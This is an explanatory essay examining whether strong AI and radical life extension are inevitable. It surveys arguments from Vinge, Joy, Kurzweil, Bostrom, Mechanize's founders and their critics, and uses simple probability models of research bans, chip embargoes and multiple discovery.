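# Are strong AI and radical life extension inevitable?

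## What is claimed, and what "inevitable" can mean

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Radical life extension means lengthening healthy human life far beyond today's limits by slowing or repairing ageing itself. Some writers hold that both will come whatever anyone decides. In its simplest form, their argument is that no one can stop the research because no one controls all of it. Many people in different firms, universities and countries pursue it for their own reasons and with their own money, so if one laboratory closes or one government bans the work, somebody elsewhere carries on.

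Critics doubt the inference that no one can stop the field because no one runs it, since a field without a director may still depend on something that only a few people control. Some also doubt that medicine can lengthen life that far. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because "inevitable" covers at least four different claims and "radical life extension" has two very different technical meanings.

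### Strong AI and how developers build it

Several neighbouring terms are in use. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means much the same as strong AI, while transformative AI means AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, whatever its abilities look like from the inside. Superintelligence is a higher bar. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out a scale with three steps. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour alone, so that a system could qualify whether or not it was conscious. (The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for a different thesis, that a suitably programmed computer would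 have a mind. Nothing in the dispute over inevitability depends on it.)

Today's leading AI models are long lists of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what output follows from a given input. Developers set these numbers by training the model. The numbers start out random. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the numbers slightly so that the guess would have been better. It repeats this over trillions of words. Later rounds of training reward answers that people prefer, or that a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. According to Borretti's essay *On Inevitability* (2026), the leading companies moved through these methods at almost the same time: bigger runs of text prediction up to 2023, then synthetic data and models that reason at length, and since then mostly reinforcement learning,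 which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Borretti takes this shared timing as a sign that the field is small, since the same researchers keep moving among the same firms.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. If a training run needs 10^25 operations and one chip performs 10^15 a second, that chip would need 10^10 seconds, or more than three hundred years. Ten thousand such chips at full speed would finish in under twelve days, but someone would have to buy them, house them and supply the electricity.

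A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. A model at the frontier this year may be ordinary two years later, so a rule that covers "frontier models" covers a changing set. *On Inevitability* counts two frontier companies, both in the same city, with each small advance costing them hundreds of billions of dollars. This narrow count leaves out DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which Borretti names in the same passage as one of the places the researchers move between.

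Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights. A developer who keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can monitor how customers use the model, refuse some of them, or withdraw it. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this, because people around the world have copies and can train them further. But training a much better model still takes data, skill and compute, which a downloaded copy does not provide. So even if no one can recall a published model, it does not follow that no one can stop the development of the next one.

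### Two meanings of radical life extension

Demographers use "radical life extension" to mean a particular rate of increase in life expectancy. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on the longevity news site Lifespan.io, puts that rate at about 0.3 years per calendar year, following a 2024 paper by the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues. The rate refers to life expectancy at birth, which is the average lifespan of an imaginary population whose members face, at each age, this year's death rate for people of that age. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* gives the same rate as three years per decade and notes that developed countries sustained it for most of the twentieth century. By this definition, radical life extension has already happened once. Whether it can continue is an open question, and Olshansky's group found that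 the gains have slowed markedly since 1990.

Aubrey de Grey, a biologist then at the University of Cambridge, considered in *Escape Velocity* (2004) how medical progress could affect remaining life expectancy, the number of years that a person of a given age can still expect to live. This number ordinarily shrinks as the person gets older. In the age range where most people die, the risk of dying within the year rises by about 10 per cent with each year of age. If medicine cut the risk at every age by about 10 per cent a year, the two changes would cancel, and a woman of 71 would face roughly the same risk as she did at 70. If risk grows with age at a rate *b* and falls with medical progress at a rate *r*, her own risk changes at the rate *b − r*. Once *r* exceeds *b*, her remaining life expectancy grows as she ages. De Grey compared her to someone who has stepped off a cliff wearing a jet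 pack. A weak thrust delays the impact, while a strong enough one carries her up.

Longevity escape velocity is the point at which treatments add more than one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. De Grey first called it "actuarial escape velocity", and in *Modest and dramatic human life extension* (2006) he explained why he thought imperfect treatments could reach it. If a first generation of therapies repairs about half of the damage that ageing has done to a middle-aged patient's cells and tissues, the patient becomes biologically younger by 15 to 20 years, then ages at about half the old speed, and is back at the starting point some thirty years after treatment began. By then, de Grey argued, researchers will have better therapies, which will make the same patient younger again, and so on without end. No single therapy has to cure ageing as long as it gives the patient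 enough time to receive the next one, so the argument depends on medicine continuing to improve for decades after the first success.

The two meanings are further apart than they may seem. At the demographers' pace, life expectancy at birth rises by nine years over three decades, while everyone who lives through those decades ages by thirty years. A country could keep that pace for a century and its people would still die of old age, as they did throughout the twentieth century. The general meaning, life far beyond today's limits through work on ageing itself, lies between the two. It requires more than the old trend in public health and ordinary medicine, but less than escape velocity.

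Writers on the "singularity" led people to discuss life extension and strong AI together. The statistician I. J. Good had reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a cleverer successor, which could then do the same. Chalmers uses the word "singularity" only for this runaway process. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and listed immortality among the things the best outcome would make achievable. Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* brought the idea to a wide audience in 2005, while de Grey was lecturing on escape velocity.

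The two arguments have overlapping audiences and the same structure. In both, the hard part is a first breakthrough, after which progress sustains itself. Good's machine helps to build the machine that replaces it, and de Grey's patient lives long enough for the next treatment. De Grey called this kind of stepwise progress "remarkably inexorable". But the work itself has little in common. A cut in the supply of advanced chips might halt the training of frontier models and barely affect a trial of an anti-ageing drug.

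### Four meanings of "inevitable"

Someone who calls a technology inevitable may mean that it will arrive eventually, or that it will arrive by a given date. They may also mean that it will arrive whatever anyone chooses, or that no one can even delay it.

It can be true that something will happen eventually even if it won't happen soon and people could prevent it. Suppose a woman buys a winter coat and wears it for ten years, until it falls apart. On the day she bought it, it was true that the coat would wear out eventually, but false that it would wear out by the following winter. It was also false that it would wear out whatever she chose, since she could have cut it up for cloth in the second year. She could also have made it last longer by wearing it only on Sundays. Aristotle made a similar point about a cloak, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom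 and Determinism* recounts. The cloak did not have to wear out, because someone could have cut it up first.

Saying that something will happen "eventually" also claims little. Borretti observes that almost anything will happen over the whole future, including human extinction, and that people jump from this to the conclusion that they may as well build superintelligence now. He compares them to a man who reasons that since he will die someday, he might as well die today. The comparison also shows that something can be bound to happen whatever anyone chooses even though people can delay it, as doctors delay death.

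Borretti proposes the word "*n*-inevitable" for claims with a deadline, where *n* is a number of years. Someone might hold that AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable, and he thinks both claims are false. Other people can check claims like these. Chalmers lists several earlier forecasts. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 1996 expected a singularity by 2021, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Good's and Yudkowsky's dates passed without the event, and Yudkowsky had long since disowned his. A missed date refutes the forecast but not the claim that the event will happen eventually, which is a reason to distrust anyone who switches from a dated claim to an undated one without saying so.

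The claim that something will happen whatever anyone chooses is a form of fatalism. Ancient philosophers discussed a version of it called the Lazy Argument. If it has always been true that you will recover from your illness, you will recover no matter what you do, so there is no point in trying. The Stoic Chrysippus answered that some outcomes are "conjoined" with others: the patient recovers because he calls the doctor. Similarly, if strong AI arrives, it will be because very many people decided to work on it and others decided to pay them, so its arrival would not show that their decisions made no difference. A defender of inevitability needs evidence that people would have made the same decisions under any realistic pressure. Such evidence is hard to get. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay sympathetic to the idea, grants that convincing proof would require running history more than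 once and getting the same result each time.

Few people say outright that no one can delay a technology, though some arguments come close. Vinge wrote that forbidding advances in automation merely ensures that someone else gets them first. Even if this is true, a ban could still cause delay, because the group in second place would usually arrive later than the leader would have. De Grey plainly believes that delay is possible. He urges people to fund his research, arguing that hesitation now will postpone the first therapies and lead to more deaths, which would make no sense if no one could influence the date.

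"Inevitable" can also mean either that an invention has to exist once or that it has to come into dominant use, a distinction the technology writer Kevin Kelly draws in *Technological Inevitability*, an excerpt from his 2010 book. AT&T, for example, showed a working picture phone at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and installed some in the city's public booths, but dropped the product ten years later, and it never had more than about 500 subscribers. A single working strong AI might be enough to bear out the hopes or fears about it. One person living to 150 would not amount to radical life extension in the demographers' sense, because life expectancy is an average over a whole population and a single long life hardly changes it.

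### Three premises

The argument for inevitability has three premises, and both technologies need all of them:

1. The thing is possible: nature permits it, and people can find out how to do it.
2. The effort to achieve it will continue for as long as it takes.
3. No one who is able to stop the effort will do so.

The arguments that strong AI and radical life extension are possible are similar. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will in time be able to emulate it, and that a close enough emulation would be an AI. De Grey argues that the body is a machine and that adequate maintenance can keep any machine working. Both arguments bear more on what is possible in principle than on what is practical, so a sceptic can accept that possibility and still think the technology is centuries away. Even Olshansky, the best-known sceptic on ageing, does not claim that radical life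 extension is impossible in principle. *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished* rules out large gains for as long as ageing stays as it is, but calls the process "inherently modifiable".

The premise people most often leave unstated is that the effort will continue. A large war could end it, as could a loss of interest or money. De Grey made his timetable conditional on funding, and in 2004 he estimated that the work on mice alone would need perhaps $100 million a year. Chalmers attached a similar condition to every step of his argument. He predicted superintelligence only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, disinclination and active prevention, and he did not think that facts about AI alone could rule these out. People who call strong AI inevitable omit this condition. Disaster or disinclination would make the second premise false, and active prevention would make the third false.

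Even if all three premises are true, they show only that the technology will come eventually. Predicting a date also requires an estimate of how fast the work will go. Showing that the technology will come "whatever anyone chooses" requires a stronger third premise, that no one is *able* to stop the effort. The current premise predicts only that people who could stop it will choose not to. Vinge's slogan, "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", does not distinguish between these two claims. He argues that governments would press on even "in deadly fear" of the result, because every advance in automation gives such an economic and military advantage over competitors. This is a reason to think that governments will not stop the work, even if they can. The usual reason for thinking that they can't is that the research is scattered among many groups.

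## The view that research is too scattered for anyone to stop

Besides competition between governments, Vinge had a second, less often quoted reason for thinking that nobody could stop the work. He thought there were four routes to greater-than-human intelligence, which made it more likely to arise. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might do so together with its users. People might become so closely linked to their computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. People who improve networks and interfaces are already on one of these routes, in most cases without recognising it. A law against building superhuman minds would not stop them, because they are not trying to build one.

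Vinge described what he would expect to see if he was wrong. Some researchers suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, which would have left the computers of 1992 as much as ten billion times too weak. In that case, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s and no runaway to follow. He gave only technical examples, naming no political event that would count against him and no ban that had failed, so his claim that nobody can stop the work rests on his reasoning about competition. He did think people could still influence the result by setting the "initial conditions", as a small push sets off an avalanche.

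### Joy's proposal to give up research

Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, asked for what Vinge thought impossible. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) proposed "relinquishment", or limiting the development of overly dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics, in which he included machines as intelligent as people. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, the products of these technologies might copy themselves, as an engineered virus can.

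Joy thought this research would be harder to control than nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and large facilities. With the new technologies, he wrote, "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." Companies were developing them for profit, outside government laboratories, and anyone can copy an idea. Joy therefore accepted much of the argument people now make that research is too scattered to stop, but he concluded that people should stop it before the knowledge spread further.

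Joy's evidence that people could stop such research was the history of biological weapons. The United States gave up developing them without waiting for anyone else to do the same. It reasoned that creating such weapons takes enormous effort but copying them is easy, so its own programme would arm its enemies. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy called the verification of a wider ban "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one". He said the difficulty depends on how hard it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. He expected verification to require inspections on an unprecedented scale, some loss of privacy, and scientists willing to blow the whistle.

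Giving up germ weapons is a weaker precedent than Joy made it look, because a government can do it without losing a large industry, as it would if it gave up genetic engineering. Joy admitted that the new technologies "do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses".

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil's forecasts had prompted Joy's alarm. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that the dangers were real and said he had helped bring them to Joy's attention. The two men differed over how much research people could or should give up. Kurzweil gave four reasons for thinking that nobody could give up a whole field.

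He wrote that nanotechnology is "far from a single, centralized effort" and consists of "myriad projects with diverse goals". It grows out of a trend towards smaller components that runs through all of technology. Engineers who shrink transistors or medical sensors contribute to it whether or not they care about nanotechnology, so a government that wanted to ban the field would have trouble saying whom the ban covered.

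Kurzweil then argued that the benefits and dangers come from the same research. The biology that may let someone build a deadly germ had already given patients human insulin and better AIDS drugs. He quoted a long passage arguing that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and throw away the bad, since medicine depends on chemistry, physics, computer science and a rich economy. He then revealed that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had killed three people in a bombing campaign against modern technology. Kurzweil agreed with Kaczynski that the good and the bad were entangled, but thought the good outweighed the bad.

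His third reason was that, in a competitive world, giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". Finally, he predicted that a ban on a broad field would only drive the work underground, where it would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation". Terrorists and other irresponsible people would then have a monopoly on the dangerous expertise.

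Some of these reasons explain why people *won't* stop the research, and others why they *can't*. Lost cures and lost income make a ban unattractive, though a sufficiently frightened government could accept both. But it cannot stop researchers it cannot find. So the claim that no one can stop the work depends on how scattered it is and how well people could hide it, which varies from field to field. Three people could hide a small laboratory far more easily than a building that uses as much electricity as a town. Kurzweil's sentence about "myriad projects" concerns nanotechnology, so anyone who applies it to strong AI or to research on ageing has to show that those fields are scattered in the same way.

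Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, that engineers should not build anything able to copy itself in a natural environment. He also suggested banning self-copying devices that carry their own instructions. An alternative is the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which each device has to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, so the server's operators can withhold them. Kurzweil also wanted oversight by regulators, computer-assisted police surveillance, and technical defences like those against computer viruses. He estimated that the harm from computer viruses was less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit from computers.

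This is a bigger concession than it may seem. Merkle's design keeps scattered machines under control by making them all depend on one server. Police who could catch a laboratory building a forbidden device could probably also catch some that broke a wider ban. If so, enforcement is possible to some degree, and the dispute is about how much a ban should cover and what society would lose by it. Kurzweil similarly said that he and Joy disagreed about "the granularity of relinquishment".

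### More's reply, and a project that had a centre

The philosopher Max More had already attacked Joy's proposal in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (May 2000), published by the Extropy Institute, which promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits. He put the chances of worldwide relinquishment at "practically zero", arguing that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered them such large benefits. He pointed out that governments had failed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect.

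Max More was also less hopeful than Kurzweil about narrow limits on research. He thought only careful developers would respect them, so a partial ban would leave the technology to careless or hostile ones. He wanted open societies to move faster and put more work into defences.

If only a few thousand people are able to build something, stopping it takes persuading or preventing those few thousand rather than all six billion people. The nuclear example supports both sides, since the bomb spread but most governments never built one.

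Research can continue even when a single government has the power to stop it, as the Manhattan Project shows. The project was about as centralised as research can be, with one government funding and directing it. Its scientists had feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, but that reason disappeared when Germany surrendered in May 1945. Some physicists then suggested stopping. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientific work, argued for carrying on, and they did. Joy attributed this mainly to momentum, and quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson's view that the bomb fell on Japan because "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no". Critics who find a central point of control in AI would therefore still need to show that someone would use it to stop the work.

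### The same argument about ageing

More thought that relinquishment would lead to more deaths from ageing as well as disease. He described ageing and death as the "serial extinction of humanity", one person at a time, and thought that anyone who held back the research would share the blame. But he also complained that crowds gathered to protest against genetically modified crops and never to demand faster research on ageing. This counts against the idea that nobody could stop the work. Kurzweil's argument depends on a great many people wanting the results badly enough to carry on, and in More's account hardly anyone was asking for them.

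*On the Inevitability of Radical Life Extension*, a 2007 essay on Fight Aging!, a website that campaigns for such research, argues that as biotechnology and computing improve, each medical project becomes cheaper and so needs fewer supporters. It predicts that "sooner or later, a determined group will gather to get the job done." Suppose that a treatment for ageing would cost $1 billion to develop today and that the cost halves every five years. After thirty years it would be about $16 million, which a single rich donor could pay. On this view, the research does not have to be popular, as long as the tools keep getting cheaper and no one can stop every group that might want to use them.

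The same essay calls the tools for repairing ageing inevitable within a few decades but not their use for that purpose, a distinction its title leaves out. Readers who wanted to benefit in their own lifetimes would have to campaign for that use. "Sooner or later" gives no date, and the dated forecasts have done less well. Fight Aging! expected replacement biological organs within ten years, but in 2017 patients who needed a heart or a kidney still depended on donors. The essay also gives no figures for the falling cost. It expects researchers to run most of their experiments as computer simulations, which would be much cheaper, but they would still have to test whether treatments work in people.

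In *Homo Deus* (2016), the historian Yuval Noah Harari expected people to make "a serious bid for immortality" this century. He argued that modern doctors treat every death as a technical failure, such as a blocked artery or a spreading tumour, so the fight against old age continues the fight against disease. If he is right, a government could not ban research on ageing without also obstructing work on heart disease and cancer. This is Kurzweil's point about entanglement, and it applies better to ageing than to most things.

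Harari also argues from competition, in a passage in Eliason's notes on *Homo Deus*. Parents who would rather not engineer their children may do it because their neighbours are, and a government that forbids the practice may worry that North Korea is producing geniuses. The notes also include an example of treatment turning into enhancement. Viagra began as a treatment for blood pressure, turned out to cure impotence, and soon attracted men who were not impotent.

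But Harari does not think the outcome is fixed. "Technology is never deterministic; it gives us options," he said in a 2017 talk at the Carnegie Council about his book *Homo Deus*. His example was a photograph of the two Koreas at night, with the South brightly lit and the North dark, although both have long had electricity. In the book he also observed that governments have resisted the temptation to use nuclear weapons since 1945. Both examples are about how people use existing technology, so they do not show that anyone can prevent a technology from being invented. Harari also wrote that for people to live to 150, medicine would have to re-engineer the body's most basic structures and processes, and that it was "by no means clear" this could happen by 2100.

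### How much the number of groups matters

None of these writers put numbers on the argument, but a simple model shows what it depends on. Suppose that 100 groups are trying to build strong AI, and each has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding in any one year, independently of the others. Each group fails with probability 0.98, so all 100 fail with probability 0.98^100, or about 0.13. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 87 per cent. For *n* groups, each with a yearly chance *p*, the formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

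Now suppose that governments close 90 of the groups. The other ten still have a 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent, chance of at least one success in the first year. Over ten years they make as many attempts as the full hundred would have made in one, so their chance of at least one success by then is 87 per cent. Under these assumptions, Vinge and Kurzweil are right that closing nine-tenths of the field delays success by years but does not prevent it.

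The result changes if all 100 groups need something that none of them can make, such as a particular kind of chip. Suppose the supplier cuts them all off, and the embargo has a 90 per cent chance of holding in a given year. Nobody can work if it holds, and everyone works as before if it fails, so the chance of a success that year is 0.1 × 0.87, or about 9 per cent. Adding more groups hardly helps, because the chance cannot go above 10 per cent however many there are. So the argument requires many groups that are also independent of one another, and its defenders tend to assume that they are independent.

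A lot depends on how the embargo fails. If smugglers always supply ten of the groups, the chance that at least one group succeeds is 18 per cent a year, the same as if governments had closed the other 90. If the embargo has an independent one-in-ten chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one success within ten years is about 60 per cent. If instead there is a one-in-ten chance that it fails permanently, and it otherwise holds permanently, the chance over ten years is about 10 per cent.

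Groups also differ in their chances of success. Suppose that ten of the hundred each have a 15 per cent chance of succeeding in a year and the other ninety each have half of one per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds is still about 87 per cent. Closing the ten strong groups cuts it to 36 per cent, but closing the ninety weak ones cuts it only to 80. A long list of laboratories is therefore poor evidence that a field is hard to stop if most of them have little chance of success. Borretti's count of two frontier AI companies, even if it is too low, suggests that AI is closer to having a few strong groups than a hundred equal ones.

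Laboratories' chances can also depend on one another in a way that makes research harder to stop. When a government closes a laboratory, its staff and investors may move to one that is still open. If the ten laboratories left open in the original example gained enough talent and money to raise their yearly chance from 2 to 20 per cent each, the overall chance would be 89 per cent, slightly higher than before the ban. Vinge's claim that a ban only lets someone else get there first depends on something like this happening. It is plausible when researchers can move freely and other countries welcome them, and less so when the countries that could host them have joined the ban.

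The groups may also fail together because they are all wrong about the same thing, as a hundred laboratories would if they shared one mistaken theory of ageing. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, the two men disagreed about this possibility. Michael Dertouzos, of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, shared Kurzweil's opposition to relinquishment but objected to presenting bold ideas to the public as inevitable. He wrote that nobody had a basis for asserting that machine intelligence either would or would not arrive. AI has advanced enormously since then, but his reasoning still applies to any goal that nobody has reached. If there is an even chance that every group is following a method that cannot work, the model's 87 per cent falls to about 43, and no number of extra groups or years can raise the chance above 50.

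### Whether strong AI could run on ordinary computers

Some who now hold that nobody can stop AI, including the company Mechanize, base their argument on the history of technology in general. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel bases his on how scattered research is. His *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* responds to a proposal from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to preserve the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Under that proposal, well-funded laboratories in several countries would stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. Goertzel objects that this assumes developers will always need huge training runs on computers that inspectors can find. If strong AI can run on ordinary machines, he writes, there is "no obvious chokepoint to govern".

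Goertzel is trying to build such a system, called Hyperon. Today's leading models learn through backpropagation, which works backwards through the whole network to find how much each parameter contributed to an error. The chips have to exchange a great deal of data to do this, so companies put them close together. Hyperon combines neural networks with logical reasoning and with programs that improve through trial and selection. For the neural networks, Goertzel favours predictive coding, in which each part of the network adjusts itself mainly using nearby information. He expects this to let many ordinary computers, or modest groups of ordinary server farms, share the work. If it does, research groups would be independent of the chip supply, and closing most of them would only delay the result.

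Goertzel is more careful than Kurzweil about the conditions this view depends on. The first of his seven "hinges", the open questions on which he thinks AI policy depends, is whether strong AI needs giant computers. He grants that if it does, governments could in principle monitor and limit it. He also argues that a stolen copy of his system would be of limited use, because much of its intelligence would come from the shared network of computers and programs around it. If so, the participants would still all depend on that network. No company would own it, but he admits that its richest members could capture the voting, which would give them some of the control he wants no one to have.

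He acknowledges that he has his "own horse in the AGI race". He believes his team is "not far from" outperforming the large companies' language models in some practical ways, so his claim that the chokepoint will disappear rests on a system that has not yet caught up with the ones built in large data centres.

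## The view that technologies arrive whatever anyone chooses

Goertzel's argument depends on a kind of AI that may not work. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) described a more general argument, which he called the technological completion conjecture. It states that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain, by one method or another, all the "important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A technology counts as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

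The conjecture concerns capabilities rather than particular machines. People flew first in balloons and later in aeroplanes, but either alone would have given them the capability of flight. Funding choices can bring some capabilities sooner than others, but Bostrom expects the neglected ones to come too. He argues that better instruments and wider knowledge will in time make a neglected route so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed". The essay on Fight Aging! used the same reasoning to predict that a small group would one day be able to afford a treatment for ageing.

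The condition that effort does not effectively cease refers to science and technology as a whole. Suppose that strong AI is possible, but every government permanently bans AI research and everybody obeys, while physics and medicine carry on. The condition would still hold, but strong AI would never arrive, so the conjecture would be false. Bostrom accepts that it could fail in this way, because people might never develop something that they could have developed. It could also fail because some technology is too difficult for any amount of effort. Nobody can use the conjecture to prove that a permanent ban would break down, because anyone who accepts it has already assumed that no such ban will last.

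Bostrom does not rely on technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and human choices hardly change it. He allows that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might come at another time, or not at all. He gives no dates, and he points out that people may obtain a capability and never use it.

### Mechanize's argument from history

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, make a much stronger claim in *The future of AI is already written*. They write that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever people choose now. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can delay the water with barriers, but it will still reach the valley floor.

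People who hold this view point first to inventors who arrived at the same thing at the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The patent office recorded Bell's as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth. The technology writer Brian Potter, quoted in the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), says the legal fight that followed cost millions of dollars before Bell's side won in 1879.

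Barnett and colleagues conclude that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites are in place. In the case of AI, they estimate from the chip company Nvidia's revenue that the compute needed for a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. This example also supports their opponents' view, since it implies that developers had to wait for the chips.

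The three founders also compare societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs' civilisation had developed separately from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farms, cities laid out in grids, money, tax officials and standing armies. The founders take this as a sign that a problem often has only one efficient solution. But the list is selective. It leaves out differences such as the ocean-going ships that brought the Spanish to Mexico, which the Aztecs did not have.

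The founders accept that a society can give up a technology that has good substitutes, as when a country replaces nuclear power with coal. They think bans fail when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" that nothing else provides, as nuclear weapons did. They say human cloning doesn't contradict this because its advantages would take decades or centuries to appear. AI, in their view, would raise output in almost every industry, so a country that refused it would soon fall far behind. They also expect machines that replace workers to outcompete tools that help them. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room, for example, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

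The founders welcome all this, and they count among the benefits medical cures that could "dramatically extend the lifespans of billions of people alive today". They close with an advertisement for software engineers who want to "help accelerate the inevitable". A company that sells automation gains when recruits and customers believe that automation is coming anyway, though that interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

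### How often people make the same discovery

Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", even those that only one person seems to have made. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* reports that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases of multiple discovery in 1922, and that Merton found more than 260 in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a post on a University of Turku blog, gives Merton's example of Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's findings remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again.

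Two years later, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote more cautiously that a discovery is inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians know who solved a problem, but they usually don't know how many others tried and failed. So nobody can say how many researchers, of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton warned that if funders cut the number far enough, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval". He was criticising officials who wanted to save money by ending duplicate research, but his warning applies equally to a government that wants to slow a field down.

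The lists also leave out inventions that somebody could have made but nobody did. The maser, the forerunner of the laser, was one of these for a long time. (Roughly) Daily quotes Potter's account of how the science and technology it needed existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them.

Even for discoveries that people did make, a list of multiples can't show how common multiples are, just as a list of twins can't show what share of births are twins. Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, collected studies that tried to measure this. In 1966 Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics, and 1.2 per cent said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through on average, the chance over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. Hill and Stein used a databank to which biologists submit nearly every protein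 structure they work out, usually before publication, and found independent teams on the same protein in 2.9 per cent of cases. The figure for American patents was far lower, at about 0.02 per cent. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds counted 1,329 rulings on who had invented something first, and Clancy compared that number with some 6.3 million patents.

Clancy used these rates to estimate how long it would take somebody else to publish an idea if its discoverer dropped it. If the chance of that is 2 to 3 per cent a year for a typical paper, the chance that nobody publishes the idea within twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent (0.97^20 to 0.98^20). Over a century, the chance that nobody finds it falls to about 8 per cent at a yearly rate of 2.5 per cent, but is still about 90 per cent at a yearly rate of 0.1 per cent. So a low rate can support Bostrom's "eventually" but gives little support to the founders'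 "quickly". The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, which Clancy doubts.

More people work on important ideas. In the protein data, the most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of being found each year, the chance that nobody finds it within twenty years is only 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that the central ideas can be counted on to be found, but the more peripheral ones cannot. The ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance nobody sees beforehand.

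The Cold War offers a closer test of convergence than Cortés and the Aztecs, because American and Soviet scientists started from the same knowledge. Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans hardly touched. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis found that the Soviets had done a lot of work on the kind of problem that had stumped him for twenty years. Scientists on opposing sides of the First World War also moved towards different subjects as the fighting went on. Neither separation lasted long enough to show whether the two sides would eventually have converged.

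Many people already regard strong AI as an important goal, so on Clancy's evidence the loss of one researcher or laboratory would probably not prevent it. Multiple discovery is good evidence that a field can do without any one person, but much weaker evidence that it would survive an attempt to stop everyone, because nearly all the evidence concerns people who were free to work. Gray could have replaced Bell because no law stopped either of them, whereas a ban on telephones would have stopped both.

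### Replies to Mechanize

*Technocalvinism*, by Luke Drago, names the founders' view after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. Drago also has a product to promote, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that serves individual users. He objects mainly that societies with the same ingredients have often made different things.

Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations shared. Drago answers that the peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never on carts, although the Maya built raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts, but people can push a wheelbarrow themselves. Builders also lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. These cases are evidence against the claim that everyone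 develops roughly the same things in the same order, but weaker evidence against the claim that everything comes eventually, since cars are now common in Mexico City. Drago replies that no evidence could refute a claim with no time limit, and that a technology can spread to a place without anyone there having invented it.

He makes a similar complaint about the founders' rule on bans. If a society gives up a technology, the founders can always say that the technology's advantage was not decisive. They can answer this complaint by naming the decisive technologies in advance, as they have done with AI. AI is therefore a fair test of the rule, but the test is still running, so it can't yet be used as evidence for the rule.

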